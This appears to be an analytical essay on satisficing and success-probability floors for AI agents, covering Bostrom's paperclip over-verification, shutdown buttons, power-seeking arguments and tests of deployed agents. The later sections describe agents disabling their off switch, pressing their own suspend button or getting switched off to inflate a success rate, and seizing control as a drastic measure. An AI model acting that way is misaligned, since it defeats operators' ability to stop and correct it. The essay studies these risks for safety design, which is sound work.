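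### A floor on success and a floor on confidence

A check can change the agent's belief without changing the outcome, so it matters whether a floor applies to the belief or the outcome. A success floor sets a minimum probability that the plan succeeds, across all the ways events could unfold. Under a confidence floor of 99.9%, the agent may not stop until it is at least 99.9% sure that the job has succeeded.

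With a reliable refill, the two lead to the same behavior in the cauldron case. Each agent checks once, refills if necessary and stops.

If the agents cannot refill the cauldron, the one with the success floor sees that no check can raise its chance of success above 99%, so it turns to its fallback rule. The one with the confidence floor checks the cauldron and in 99% of runs becomes sure enough to stop, although the check makes the cauldron no more likely to be full. More checks can barely raise that share, because the agent's average confidence across runs must stay at 99%, so it can reach 99.9% confidence in at most 0.99/0.999, or 99.1%, of them.

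The success floor also has a weakness, since it can let the agent ignore evidence that a run may fail. Suppose the floor is 98%, which the agent meets without checking. It then happens to notice that the water looks low, and its belief in success drops to 60%. The success floor doesn't require it to act, because the permitted 2% of failures can include runs like this one. The confidence floor does require a refill, which is probably what the person who set the task would want.

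But a confidence floor has to hold in every run, and sometimes no amount of checking will meet it. With the possibly stuck check in the earlier table, doubt never falls below 0.103%, so an agent with a 99.95% floor can't stop, and each pass after the third makes it slightly less sure. An agent that starts with a success floor can end up in the same position if it recalculates its probability of success from its current beliefs at every step and requires the new figure to meet the floor.

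### The over-verification problem

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* describes an AI that can't stop checking whether it has met its only goal, which is to make exactly one million paperclips. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, uses ten paperclips instead. Once the ten seem to exist, the agent always finds it more valuable to become surer of them than to stop. Bostrom's reason is that the agent can never entirely rule out that it hallucinated the paperclips or has false memories of making them. This is also called the over-verification problem.

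The argument applies to a probability maximizer. If a recount finds only nine paperclips, the agent can make a tenth, so recounting raises the probability of success. The agent keeps recounting as long as another count might reveal a shortfall it can fix. A priced agent and a floor agent would stop, as they did when buying copies. An agent with a confidence floor stops if its checks can raise its confidence to that floor.

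An agent that wants certainty but doubts its memory or senses also needs more equipment. A faulty camera could spoil every recount made with it, so the agent soon reaches the flat part of the table, where further recounts barely help, and needs a different instrument. It then needs a third to guard against faults that the first two share. Bostrom's wider argument about infrastructure starts from this demand for equipment.

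People seldom behave like this, partly because rechecking one thing takes time away from others. Giving an AI several goals doesn't necessarily have the same effect. Suppose it wants a designer suit, a handbag and a watch. Once it appears to have all three, any of them could still be a fake, and it has nothing left to do except check.

### Deadlines and recurring goals

One proposed solution is to limit the goal in time as well as in size. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* imagines a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Gallow argues that this agent would be irrational to improve its own mind or hoard resources first, because that would only delay the milk.

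Asking for the milk "as soon as possible" works until the milk arrives. The agent can then still doubt that it delivered the milk, and if it didn't, a late delivery is better than none. Even if the milk loses half its value with every hour of delay, correcting the mistake after ten hours saves about a thousandth of the original value. An agent with no other use for its resources would therefore keep checking after the delivery, and the instruction sets no point at which it should stop.

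If the goal is instead "Deliver the milk within the next ten minutes", nothing the agent does after the ten minutes are up can change whether it succeeded. An agent that cares only about meeting the deadline then gains nothing from further checks. *Superintelligence 12* also notes that short time horizons make long-term investments in infrastructure less valuable than working directly on the task.

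The deadline has to apply to the delivery itself, because an agent told to be 99.99% sure that it delivered the milk on time can still gather evidence the next day. A probability maximizer that doubts its clock also has a small reason to continue after the deadline, since there might be time left. And a deadline doesn't limit what the agent does before it, so a date ten years away leaves room for a great many checks.

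Recurring goals can also limit checking. Suppose an agent must make exactly ten million paperclips every year. It could take over the planet's resources to recount this year's batch, but people might resist, or the project might cause a disaster that stops next year's production. After thousands of recounts, either danger is probably greater than the remaining chance of a miscount. If another recount would reduce this year's failure probability by one in a billion but add a one-in-a-million risk of losing next year's batch, an agent that values the two years equally should skip the recount.

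Part of this protection comes from the deadline at the end of each year, after which a recount can't improve that year's result. The rest applies only when checking endangers future production, so a quiet recount that uses few resources and puts nothing at risk is still worth making until December 31. Unlike a single ten-minute errand, the recurring goal also gives the agent a reason to protect its factory in all future years.

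## Setting the floor, the budget and the fallback

How many copies or checks a floor agent buys depends on the minimum success probability that someone set in advance. That person can test the choice by working out how costly a failure would have to be to justify it. Shops have a standard rule for this, and the British government used a version of it to decide how reliable the country's electricity supply should be.

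### From a floor to an implied value

Suppose a shop has to order stock before it knows the demand. Every unsold unit costs it o, and every missed sale costs it u. If it already plans to order q units, one more prevents a missed sale when demand exceeds q and goes unsold otherwise. The shop should keep adding units as long as

u × P(demand > q) > o × P(demand ≤ q)

At the best order size, the two sides are equal. If p is the probability that the stock covers demand, then u(1 − p) = op, which gives

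u/o = p / (1 − p)

This is the newsvendor rule. *Notes on the Newsvendor Model*, a set of lecture notes, gives it as p = u/(u + o), where p is the service level.

In a worked example from MIT OpenCourseWare, a shop buys Christmas ornaments for $55, sells them for $80 and marks down any leftovers to $40. The shop loses $25 on each missed sale and $15 on each leftover, so the best service level is 25/(25 + 15), or 62.5%. Six ornaments would cover demand 45% of the time and seven would cover it 75% of the time, so the shop should order seven.

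We can also run the rule backwards, from the floor to the cost of a missed sale. A 99% floor implies that a missed sale costs 99 times as much as a leftover, and a 99.9% floor implies 999 times. For the ornaments, that is $1,485 and $14,985 per missed sale, while the lost profit is only $25. The shop may have other reasons to avoid running out, such as keeping its regular customers, but if nobody can explain why they are worth that much, the floor is too high.

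The newsvendor rule assigns a cost to each missing unit. For a task that either succeeds or fails, the shadow price serves the same purpose. At a 99.9% floor, the agent using independent copies of a device buys a third copy, at 111 times the device's price per unit of added probability, but not a fourth, at 1,111 times. The floor therefore makes sense if success is worth between 111 and 1,111 times the price of a device. If a device costs $100 and success is worth $50,000, or 500 times as much, then 99.9% is a reasonable floor and 99.99% is too high.

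One objection to a floor is that anyone who knows the cost of a failure could give the agent that figure instead. *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* (1981) takes roughly this view. It compares chance constraints with models that put a price on correcting shortfalls, and concludes that chance-constrained programming is "seriously deficient as a modeling technique". It argues that the two approaches are not economically equivalent even when they are mathematically equivalent.

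The objection is persuasive when the price is well known and costs are stable. But a fixed price can also cause runaway buying, as it did when reserves became a thousand times cheaper and the agent given a price held six times as many. It is safer to use the price to choose the floor, give the agent that floor, and recalculate it when costs change.

### Britain's three-hour standard

Britain's legal standard for electricity supply allows an expected three hours of shortage a year, equivalent to a floor of about 99.97% of hours. The UK government's *Reliability Standard Methodology* (2013) derives this standard from the cost of a new gas-fired plant for peak demand, £47.18 a year per kilowatt of capacity, and the loss to customers from a shortage, £16.95 for each kilowatt-hour they don't receive.

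An extra kilowatt of capacity supplies one more kilowatt-hour in every hour of shortage. If the grid expects H hours of shortage a year, the extra kilowatt saves customers £16.95 × H. It is worth building until that saving falls to £47.18, so

H = 47.18 / 16.95 = 2.78 hours

This differs slightly from the shop's rule, because the plant costs the same whether or not anyone uses its power. The implied value of a missing unit is 1/(1 − p) times the cost of a unit of capacity for the same period, instead of the shop's p/(1 − p). At 99%, that is 100 times instead of 99.

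The answer of 2.78 hours is less precise than it looks. The value of lost electricity came from a survey by the consultancy London Economics, which asked households and small businesses what they would pay to avoid an outage and what compensation they would accept for one. The government used the compensation figure, which was larger. The best standard ranged from 0.9 to 6.4 hours, depending on whose losses were counted and what a plant cost. At the time, France had a standard of three hours, the Netherlands four and Ireland eight.

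In practice, Britain has bought much more reliability than the standard requires. NESO, the company that runs the grid, expects less than 0.1 hours of shortage in the winter of 2026/27 (*Winter Outlook 2026/27 Early View*, 2026). Its *Winter Outlook* (2026), published in October, describes the position as largely unchanged. If someone had bought all this capacity at the official cost of a new plant, the implied value of lost electricity would be at least £47,180 / 0.1, or about £472,000 per megawatt-hour, which is 28 times the official figure.

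The comparison is rough because the cost figures are more than ten years old, and keeping an existing plant open may cost less than building one. The forecast also describes expected conditions, whereas NESO buys capacity to prepare for worse scenarios. NESO estimates the regret from buying each amount of capacity in each scenario, using the official value of lost electricity if the amount is too small and the cost of a new plant if it is too large. It then picks the amount with the smallest worst-case regret.

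But NESO has also gone beyond this rule. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Panel of Technical Experts Report on the NESO Electricity Capacity Report 2026* (2026) notes that NESO added a risk premium in 2025 and 2026 to keep reliability at the level earlier decisions had set. For 2027/28, the premium makes up 0.4 of the 5 gigawatts that NESO recommended buying in the last auction before that winter. The UK government's *Panel of Technical Experts Report July 2024* (2024) warned that critics might call a 6.8-gigawatt target, which corresponded to about 0.1 hours of shortage, increasingly risk averse.

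The 2026 panel wants the government to update the standard to match the reliability it evidently prefers. The panel also points out that a blackout would hurt NESO's reputation, while excess capacity costs NESO nothing. It found no evidence that NESO had substantially exploited this position, but anyone who is held responsible for failures and doesn't pay to prevent them has a reason to set the floor too high.

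### One task or a thousand

"99% success on 1,000 tasks" can mean two very different things. One is that each task has a 99% chance of success, in which case about ten will fail. The other is a 99% chance that all 1,000 succeed. If the tasks are independent, each may then fail with a probability of at most

1 − 0.99^(1/1,000) ≈ 0.00001

or about one in 100,000. With independent copies, the first meaning requires two devices per task and the second requires five, so the total goes from 2,000 to 5,000 devices. If the agent bought only two per task, all the tasks would succeed about 0.004% of the time.

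*Chance-Constrained Stochastic Programming under Variable Reliability Levels* (Elçi, Noyan and Bülbül, 2018) warns that a high joint floor over many conditions typically requires each one to be nearly certain, which can lead to very conservative plans. It recommends a joint floor when the conditions together make up a single goal, and separate floors when they are different goals. For example, a joint floor suits a spacecraft that needs every part to work, but a repair service with 1,000 customers probably needs a separate floor for each customer.

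When the tasks may not be independent, the planner can divide the permitted probability of failure equally among them. This is the Bonferroni method, and it works however the failures are related, because the chance of at least one failure is never more than the sum of the separate chances. But an equal split can be wasteful. Suppose a job has two parts, and devices cost 1 each for the first part and 9 each for the second. Each device fails one time in ten, and the agent can buy fractions of a device.

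| Permitted failure, first part | Permitted failure, second part | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 23.0 |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 21.4 |

The second split is the cheapest because it gives both parts the same shadow price. It also puts most failures where reliability is expensive, which may be unfair if the parts are places where people live. In Elçi and her coauthors' model of relief supplies after an earthquake, the planner can require a lower failure probability for a more critical town.

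### Starting again after a setback

An agent can apply its floor once, when it chooses a plan, or reapply it after every setback. Suppose an agent with a 99% floor has a plan that costs 1 and meets a setback in 0.5% of runs. After a setback, the job fails unless the agent pays 1,000 for a repair, which works 99% of the time.

If a 99% floor applies only at the start, the agent never makes the repair, because the plan already succeeds 99.5% of the time. If the floor applies again after a setback, the agent must make the repair, which raises its expected cost from 1 to 6 and its overall success probability to 99.995%. If the repair fails, the floor applies again and the agent must attempt another, so the 99% floor in effect requires near-certain success.

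Average spending can still be modest, because each repair happens only a hundredth as often as the one before. The average becomes infinite if each repair costs at least 100 times as much as the previous one. Even if every repair costs the same, there is no limit to what a single unlucky run can cost.

Judging each step separately can also make an agent miss its overall target. A commenter on *Satisficers want to become maximisers* imagines a game-show contestant who wants an expected prize of nine paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, then ten if she refuses the nine. The offer of nine meets her target when judged alone, so she accepts it. But before the toss, her expected prize is only 8.5 if she plans to accept the nine, and exactly nine if she plans to refuse it and take the ten.

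Armstrong added the example to his post as a case where a satisficer would want to become a maximizer. But as another commenter observed, an agent that chooses a whole strategy at the start does not need to rewrite itself.

### When a forecast costs money even if it is free

Suppose an agent must never let its estimated chance of success fall below the floor. In the discussion of the same post, Armstrong predicts that such an agent would blind itself or turn itself off once it reached the floor, because then no new information could lower its estimate. The agent can't expect evidence to change its estimate on average, so if the estimate is exactly at a 99% floor, any informative test risks pushing it below.

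*Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis* (Blau, 1974) gives a related example from operations research, a chance-constrained problem in which information has negative value and perfect information is worse than partial information. Free information normally can't make an agent worse off, because the agent can ignore it.

In a small example, a winter is severe with probability 1%. Enough capacity for a normal winter costs 10, and enough for a severe one costs 100. The floor is 99%. A partial forecast detects half of all severe winters and never gives a false alarm.

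| Forecast | Expected cost if the floor applies after the forecast | Expected cost if the floor applies once, before it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10 | 10 |
| Partial | 10.45 | 9.95 |
| Perfect | 10.9 | 9.9 |

Without a forecast, the agent buys the cheaper capacity and succeeds 99% of the time. In the middle column, the agent has to buy the expensive capacity whenever it learns that a severe winter is coming, so it would pay to avoid the forecast. In the last column, a forecast saves money only because the agent buys nothing for a winter it knows will be severe.

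Researchers argued about Blau's dilemma for more than a decade. Charnes and Cooper (1975) replied, and Jagannathan later showed that the anomaly disappears if the planner maximizes a utility function instead. But according to *Response to “Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models”* (1987), the utility problem is not equivalent to the original, so it doesn't refute examples like Blau's. Nau (1987), in *Blau's Dilemma Revisited*, used one of Jagannathan's examples to illustrate how hard it is to explain the value of information under a chance constraint.

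Instructions are usually safer if they apply the floor once, to the agent's whole plan for responding to what it learns. A separate rule, such as a minimum effort in severe winters, should cover runs that are going badly. The instructions should also require the agent to run tests that use few resources and to leave its sensors on.

### A spending cap

A resource cap protects against floors that take far more resources to meet than anyone expected. It should apply to every run, because a cap on average use still permits an occasional run that uses an enormous amount. It should also cover every resource the agent can use. If it covers only money, the agent can stay under it by using more computing time.

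The value of success is an upper bound on the cap, since an agent that spends more than success is worth would have done better not to try. Usually the cap can be much lower. In the example where success was worth $50,000, the three devices cost $300, so a cap of $1,000 leaves $700 for unexpected costs.

An agent with both a floor and a cap may find that no plan satisfies both. Even without the cap, there may be no plan that meets the floor, for example because of a shared fault. A planner with a good model of the task can check beforehand whether the floor is attainable. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) describes the method, which is to solve a planning problem where reaching the goal scores 1 and nothing else affects the score. The best score is the highest attainable probability of success, which the planner can compute without carrying out the plan. Any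 state with a best score of zero is a dead end.

### Four fallbacks

The devices with a shared fault in the earlier example cost 1 each, and no number of them can succeed more than 99.5% of the time, so the agent can't reach its floor of 99.9%. The table compares four fallback rules, with a cap of 5 for the second and a penalty of 1,000 for the third.

| Fallback rule | Copies bought | Success probability |
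| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximize probability at any cost | No limit | Approaches 99.5% |
| Maximize probability within the cap | 5 | 99.499% |
| Accept a fixed penalty for failure | 3 | 99.41% |
| Stop and report | None until someone answers | Zero until someone answers |

The first rule turns the floor agent into a probability maximizer. Each additional copy brings success slightly closer to 99.5%, and the rule ignores cost, so the agent always buys another. If the floor were 99.49% instead of 99.5%, the agent would stop after four copies.

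*Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* describes a version of this rule that lets the agent save money by giving up once the goal is out of reach. Here, though, another copy always raises the chance of success a little, so the goal is never out of reach.

An unreachable target creates a further problem for agents that learn by trial and error. When no action meets its target, the learner in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* favors actions it has rarely tried. That may be a good way to find a solution if one exists, but if none does, it would lead an agent using real equipment toward its least tested methods.

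Under the second rule, the agent spends right up to its cap. Its fourth and fifth copies together add less than a tenth of a percentage point to its chance of success. With a cap of 1,000, it would buy 1,000 copies for almost no further benefit, so the rule is sensible only if the cap is.

The third rule makes this a priced agent. It buys the third copy, which costs 122 per unit of added probability, and declines the fourth, which costs 1,289. With a penalty of 1, it would give up immediately. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* explains why the agent must be able to pay the penalty and quit at any point. Without that option, some states would count as slightly worse than a dead end, however large the penalty.

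An agent that stops and reports can say that the best it found was just under 99.5%, and that two copies would give 98.6% and three would give 99.41%. A person can then lower the floor, drop the task or look for the shared fault, a choice none of the other rules offers. The drawback is delay, which an ambulance service can't accept. For urgent tasks, the agent could follow the third rule within a cap while it waits for an answer.

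The agent should also be able to report that the floor is unreachable without proving it, because trying to prove it could use up the whole budget. It should report when it has used up a set search budget, or when the multiplier λ keeps rising but the success probability gets no closer to the floor.

### Forbidding too much success

Some researchers have considered an upper limit on the chance of success as well as a lower one. If only extreme measures can raise that chance from 99.9% to 99.9999%, an upper limit of 99.95% might rule them out.

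In *Not all non maximisers become maximisers*, Armstrong introduced the doubly bounded satisficer, which acts so that its expected utility falls between two bounds, q and r. If utility is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the bounds are a floor and a ceiling on the probability of success. Such an agent generally won't turn itself into a maximizer, because that could take it above the ceiling.

Its behavior is odd, however. In one of Armstrong's examples, the agent sees two random numbers between 0 and 1 and receives the one it picks. If its bounds are just above and below 1/2, it can satisfy them by picking at random. If they are close to 2/3, it has to pick the higher number, as a maximizer would. Other bounds lead to strange rules, such as picking the higher number only when both are above 1/2 and picking at random otherwise. (That rule averages 25/48, not the 19/48 given in the post.) Armstrong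 says the design is not directly useful.

The main weakness is that a ceiling on success doesn't limit the resources the agent uses. Suppose the floor is 99% and the ceiling is 99.5%, and the agent has bought six independent copies, which succeed 99.9999% of the time. It can satisfy the ceiling by abandoning 0.6% of its runs at random, which lowers its success rate to 99.4% but doesn't reduce what it has bought. Requiring the plan that uses the fewest resources would prevent this, but an agent with that requirement would have had no reason to exceed the floor.

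A ceiling can also rule out good plans. If the bounds are 99.2% and 99.5%, two copies are too few and three are too many, so the agent has to choose randomly between two and three or sabotage some of its runs. The agent may also prefer not to receive information if it can't first modify itself to ignore that information. And if someone applies the bounds to each outcome instead of to the average, the agent goes back to maximizing a probability, now that of landing between the bounds.

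Jobst Heitzig and several coauthors have developed a more practical version. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes how their project began with agents that make the expected value of some variable equal to a target. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) extends this to several quantities at once. The user specifies an aspiration set, which contains every acceptable combination of expected totals. In the paper's example, the agent must buy ten oranges or apples in any mix, for at most one euro each.

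Their method also offers a way to handle setbacks. After every step, the agent replaces its old aspiration with a new one that it can still fulfill, chosen so that the average over everything that might have happened stays within the original set. Suppose the target is a 99% chance of success, and the next step leads to a setback 1% of the time. After a setback, the agent can succeed at most 60% of the time, and otherwise it can reach any probability up to 100%. The method keeps the target at the same relative position within each range, so the agent aims for 99.4% if all goes well and 59.6% after a setback:

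0.99 × 0.994 + 0.01 × 0.596 ≈ 0.99

It never has to chase a 99% target that has become impossible, and it doesn't abandon the run either.

Many actions can satisfy an aspiration, and Dima and colleagues propose several criteria intended to help the agent choose safer ones. The method requires a complete model of a finite environment that never returns to an earlier state. Its guarantees also hold only on average, so a limit on expected spending still permits a rare run that spends far more. An aspiration set that includes limits on money, energy and time, together with a hard cap on each run, addresses this danger more directly than a ceiling on success does.

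### Testing a deployed floor

A tester can tell which kind of agent it is dealing with from what the agent buys, regardless of the agent's instructions. Suppose three agents buying independent copies each start with a budget of 10. The floor agent has a success-probability floor of 99.9%, and the priced agent has λ = 500. The tester changes one condition at a time and counts the copies each agent buys.

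| Condition | Floor agent | Priced agent | Probability maximizer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Floor lowered to 99% | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Budget raised to 100 | 3 | 3 | 100 |
| Copies become 1,000 times cheaper | 3 | 6 | 10,000 |
| A shared fault limits success to 99.5% | Follows its fallback rule | 3 | 10 |

The last row matters most, because a floor agent can pass every other test and still have a fallback rule that makes it use resources without limit. The tester should therefore always include at least one floor the agent can't reach.

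For each run, the tester should record the cost of the last purchase and the probability it added. Dividing the cost by the added probability gives the marginal price, which the tester can compare with the value of success. If success is worth 500 devices and the agent buys a fourth copy at 1,111 devices per unit of probability, either its floor is too high or it isn't following its floor.

These tests take far fewer runs than the thousands needed to demonstrate 99.9% reliability. A few runs can show that an agent's spending rises with its budget. The tester can also cause a setback halfway through a run, or offer a free check that might reveal bad news.

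The warning signs are:

- The agent spends more when its budget grows, although the floor and the task are the same.
- It succeeds far more often than the floor requires, and a cheaper plan was available.
- Its last purchases cost more than the success they add is worth.
- It spends little of what the cap covers and a lot of something the cap leaves out.
- After a small setback, its spending jumps and keeps climbing.
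- It turns down free information, or switches off a sensor once its estimate has reached the floor.
- It never reports that a floor is out of reach, even when the tester has made sure that it is.

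## Whether a bounded goal with a high floor leads to open-ended acquisition

Bostrom and Soares expect some of these warning signs, such as spending that grows with the budget, from a powerful AI even if its goal is as modest as filling one cauldron. Their argument works for an agent that maximizes its probability of success. It doesn't apply to a floor agent with a moderate floor, but a floor close to 100% can force the agent to guard against very unlikely events, including someone switching it off.

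### The broom that is 99.9% sure

Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, bases the cauldron example on *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. In Soares's version, the broom runs a program that looks for the action with the highest expected score, and only a full cauldron scores. If the broom is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full and has resources to spare, it will always look for ways to use them to raise that probability, even though the goal seems limited because extra water earns nothing. The cauldron might have a leak, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim, so the broom keeps fetching water.

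Bostrom's name for the general problem is infrastructure profusion. As *Superintelligence 12* summarizes it, an AI pursuing some goal redirects most resources to infrastructure, at our expense, and even an apparently self-limiting goal can lead to this. His AI that never stops checking its paperclips is one example. The argument behind both cases has four premises:

1. The agent is never completely certain of success.
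2. However likely success already is, some further action would make it slightly likelier.
3. The agent prefers a likelier success to a less likely one, whatever resources the difference takes.
4. The further actions take more and more resources, including some that other people need.

The conclusion is that the agent keeps acquiring resources without limit.

The first premise is plausible for any agent with fallible senses. The second can fail if an agent runs out of better plans or if further meddling would do more harm than good. The three agents differ mainly in whether the third premise holds for them.

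| Agent | Does it want a likelier success at any cost? | When it stops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability maximizer | Yes | When no available action raises its success probability |
| Priced agent | No, it pays at most λ per unit of added probability | When the next gain would cost more than that |
| Floor agent | Only while it is below its floor | At the floor, if it can reach it |

Once the priced agent has a 99.9% chance of success, further effort can add at most 0.001 to that probability, so the agent will spend at most 0.001λ more in total. If a full cauldron is worth 1,000 pails of water to the broom, the broom will fetch at most one more pail. This limits the agent's spending but not the quantity it acquires, so it can still take a great deal of something if each unit requires very little spending, as the reserve example showed.

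Soares attributes the broom's behavior to maximizing expected score. He contrasts this with a "task-like" goal, which an agent pursues without trying too hard, even when it has ample resources. A success floor is one way to specify such a goal.

### Hazards larger than the permitted failure

The floor also determines how much the agent has to do before it can stop. Suppose a hazard occurs with probability h and always causes the task to fail. However well the agent does everything else, its failure probability is at least h. If h is greater than δ, no plan that leaves the hazard alone can meet the floor.

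If there is a 0.1% chance that someone will switch the agent off before it finishes, an agent with a 99% floor can ignore it, because it uses up only a tenth of the permitted chance of failure. With a 99.9999% floor, the same risk is 1,000 times the permitted chance of failure. The agent must then reduce the risk to one in a million or less, or arrange for the task to succeed even if someone switches the agent off.

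The same test applies to every other hazard. Suppose there is a 3% chance that the broom's pail leaks, 0.1% that someone switches the broom off, 0.02% that the well runs dry, 0.005% that someone empties the cauldron, and 0.0002% that an earthquake tips it over.

| Floor | Permitted failure | Hazards the broom must reduce |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 1% | Leaking pail |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | Leaking pail, being switched off, dry well |
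| 99.9999% | 0.0001% | All five |

Small hazards also add up. A 99.9999% floor permits a one-in-a-million chance of failure. A hundred independent hazards of one in ten million each would together exceed that limit about tenfold, although each alone is only a tenth of it.

This is the best argument that floor agents can be dangerous, because it doesn't require the agent to want anything beyond its floor. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats possible human override as a drawback for any goal that takes time, but concedes that an agent that stops optimizing at a threshold "may never price the veto at all". The concession holds at a 99% floor, where a 0.1% chance of override is small enough to ignore, but at 99.9999% the agent can't meet its floor without doing something about that risk.

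The broom can reduce this risk without resisting shutdown. If the 0.1% chance is spread evenly over an hour's work, finishing in 3.6 seconds would cut it to one in a million. The broom could also ask someone to complete the job if it stops. Disabling the switch is another option. All of these can satisfy the floor, and a floor agent chooses the one with the lowest cost.

The person who sets the task could try to remove the agent's reason to resist shutdown by counting shutdown as success. Soares considers an agent whose goal changes from filling a cauldron to being suspended when someone presses a button. If being suspended is easier than filling the cauldron, the agent has an incentive to get the button pressed. An agent with a success-probability floor may do the same, because pressing its own button could be the easiest way to meet the floor.

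Another approach is to give the agent the same expected score whether or not anyone presses the button. According to Soares, this is equivalent to having the agent assume that nobody ever will press it. The agent doesn't tamper with the button, but it will approve a software update that deletes the button's code. Soares wanted a method that lets operators switch the agent's goal, gives the agent no incentive to control the switch, and gives it an incentive to keep the switch working. In 2017 he knew of no method that did all three.

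Applying the floor only to runs in which nobody switches the agent off also has a weakness, because the agent can meet a higher floor without filling any more cauldrons. Suppose it succeeds in 990 of 1,000 runs, or 99%. If it gets itself switched off in nine of the ten failing runs, those runs no longer count, and its success rate rises to 990 of 991, or 99.9%.

### Whose cost counts

"Least cost" means least by the agent's own measure. Suppose the broom can meet its floor either by paying people 200 to stand by and finish the job, or by spending 1 to disable its switch, which does 5,000 worth of harm to others. It disables the switch if its measure covers only its own spending, but pays the people if the measure also includes the harm.

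Soares quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says that when a system optimizes a function of many variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. People who care about one of those other variables may find the solution very undesirable.

The priced agent and the floor agent respond differently to a resource that their measure doesn't count. Suppose either agent can run independent copies of a program on strangers' computers, each copy fails one time in ten, and the measure excludes the strangers. Every extra copy slightly raises the probability of success without raising the measure, so the priced agent keeps adding copies at any positive λ, as a probability maximizer would. A floor agent with a 99.9999% floor needs six copies, but it has no reason to prefer six to six million, because neither number adds anything to the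 measure.

Even a small charge on every resource makes a large difference here. If each copy costs 0.01, the floor agent runs exactly six copies, and a priced agent with λ = 1,000,000 stops at eight.

Counting the harm restrains a priced agent more reliably than a floor agent. A priced agent that has reached 99.9% will do at most 0.001λ of further harm, because the remaining gain is worth no more than that to it. A floor agent treats its floor as a requirement, so if disabling the switch is the only plan that meets the floor, it will disable the switch whether the harm is 5,000 or 5 million. It therefore needs a cap on harm as well as the cap on spending, with a safe fallback rule for when no plan satisfies the floor and both caps.

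One commenter on *Superintelligence 12* proposed something close to this for an AI that makes ten paperclips. The AI would have limits on its computing cycles, energy and the area it could affect, and would accept 89–95% certainty. The commenter added that Bostrom examines very similar suggestions and still concludes that constraining the AI would be extremely difficult. As with a spending cap, the limits have to cover every resource that matters, including ones nobody thought to list.

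Some people argue that a superintelligent agent would acquire more resources and technology because its costs of acquiring them would be low. Gallow replies that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says that its costs are low is assuming something about its desires. This is a good reason not to guess at an unknown mind's costs. It is less persuasive when someone has told the agent to save a physical quantity such as electricity, because a more capable agent may be able to build the same device with less of it.

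### Drastic measures have their own risks

An attempt to seize control can fail, and it can ruin a task that was going well. A commenter on *Satisficers want to become maximisers* suggested that a satisficer might make modest demands instead of taking over the world, because a takeover would provoke opposition and perhaps lead to its defeat.

To test this reply, suppose a hazard will ruin the task with probability h, and the only way to remove it is a drastic measure that ruins the task with probability r. Nothing else can go wrong. A probability maximizer takes the measure whenever r is less than h. A floor agent takes it only if h is above δ and r is at most δ. With h at 0.1%, the agents do the following.

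| Risk of the drastic measure (r) | Probability maximizer | Floor agent, 99% | Floor agent, 99.9999% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | Leaves the hazard alone | Leaves the hazard alone | No plan meets the floor |
| 0.01% | Takes the measure | Leaves the hazard alone | No plan meets the floor |
| 0.00001% | Takes the measure | Leaves the hazard alone | Takes the measure |

A very high floor therefore rules out most drastic measures as well as most hazards. In the two cells where no plan meets the floor, the agent's behavior depends on its fallback rule. An agent that reports the problem does nothing drastic, but one that maximizes its probability of success takes the drastic measure at a risk of 0.01%.

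The reply gives good protection against agents that are likely to fail when they try something drastic, but less against more capable ones. As an agent gets better at seizing control without mishap, r falls, while h and δ may stay the same.

### Some power or all of it

It may not be rational for an agent to pursue more power, even if that power would help it reach its goal. Gallow notes that being a billionaire would help him pursue his own ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Likewise, his example agent that has to fetch milk as soon as possible is not likely to seek power, because doing so would take time.

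The instruction to hurry restrains the milk agent by penalizing delay. Without it, the agent would maximize the probability that the milk ever arrives, and a year of preparation would be worthwhile if it made delivery even slightly more certain. The example is a good argument that a bounded goal with a penalty attached need not lead to hoarding, but it doesn't apply to the broom, which faces no penalty for delay.

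In Gallow's main results, an agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires is biased toward choices that leave less to chance, preserve its current desires and give it more choices later. Gallow finds no similar bias toward survival, resources or technology, and concludes that the results at best weakly support Bostrom's fear of catastrophe. A floor agent's goal is not random, however. It limits how much the agent may leave to chance, and a floor of 99.9999% allows at most a one-in-a-million chance of failure.

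Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three easily confused claims. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the further claim that they would pursue them to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Thorstad agrees that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

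The hazard argument partly answers Thorstad's question about degree, since the agent needs enough power to bring its total risk of failure down to δ. That may be very little, and the broom might need only a second pail and a locked door. The agent has a reason to disempower everyone only if people remain a hazard above δ under every milder plan, the drastic plan fails with probability at most δ, and any milder plan that would also work is worse by the agent's own measure. A high floor makes the first condition more likely to hold and the second less likely. The third depends on whose losses the agent counts.

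Language models might take those harms into account without a complete list of them. Thorstad told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then used an example from Russell, asking whether it would give every living human tumors to speed up the research. The model refused and gave moral reasons, which suggests that a model can recognize a harm that its instructions leave out. But his test is weak evidence about what an agent would do, because the question spelled out the harm, and in a long plan the harm may be a side effect that nobody mentions.

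Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the idea that agents seek power. He measures an agent's power by the range of probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about. He proves that an agent that maximizes expected utility and has random goals is more likely to choose an option that keeps every distribution it could otherwise bring about and adds new ones. If the option expands the range in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1 and will run some risk to get it.

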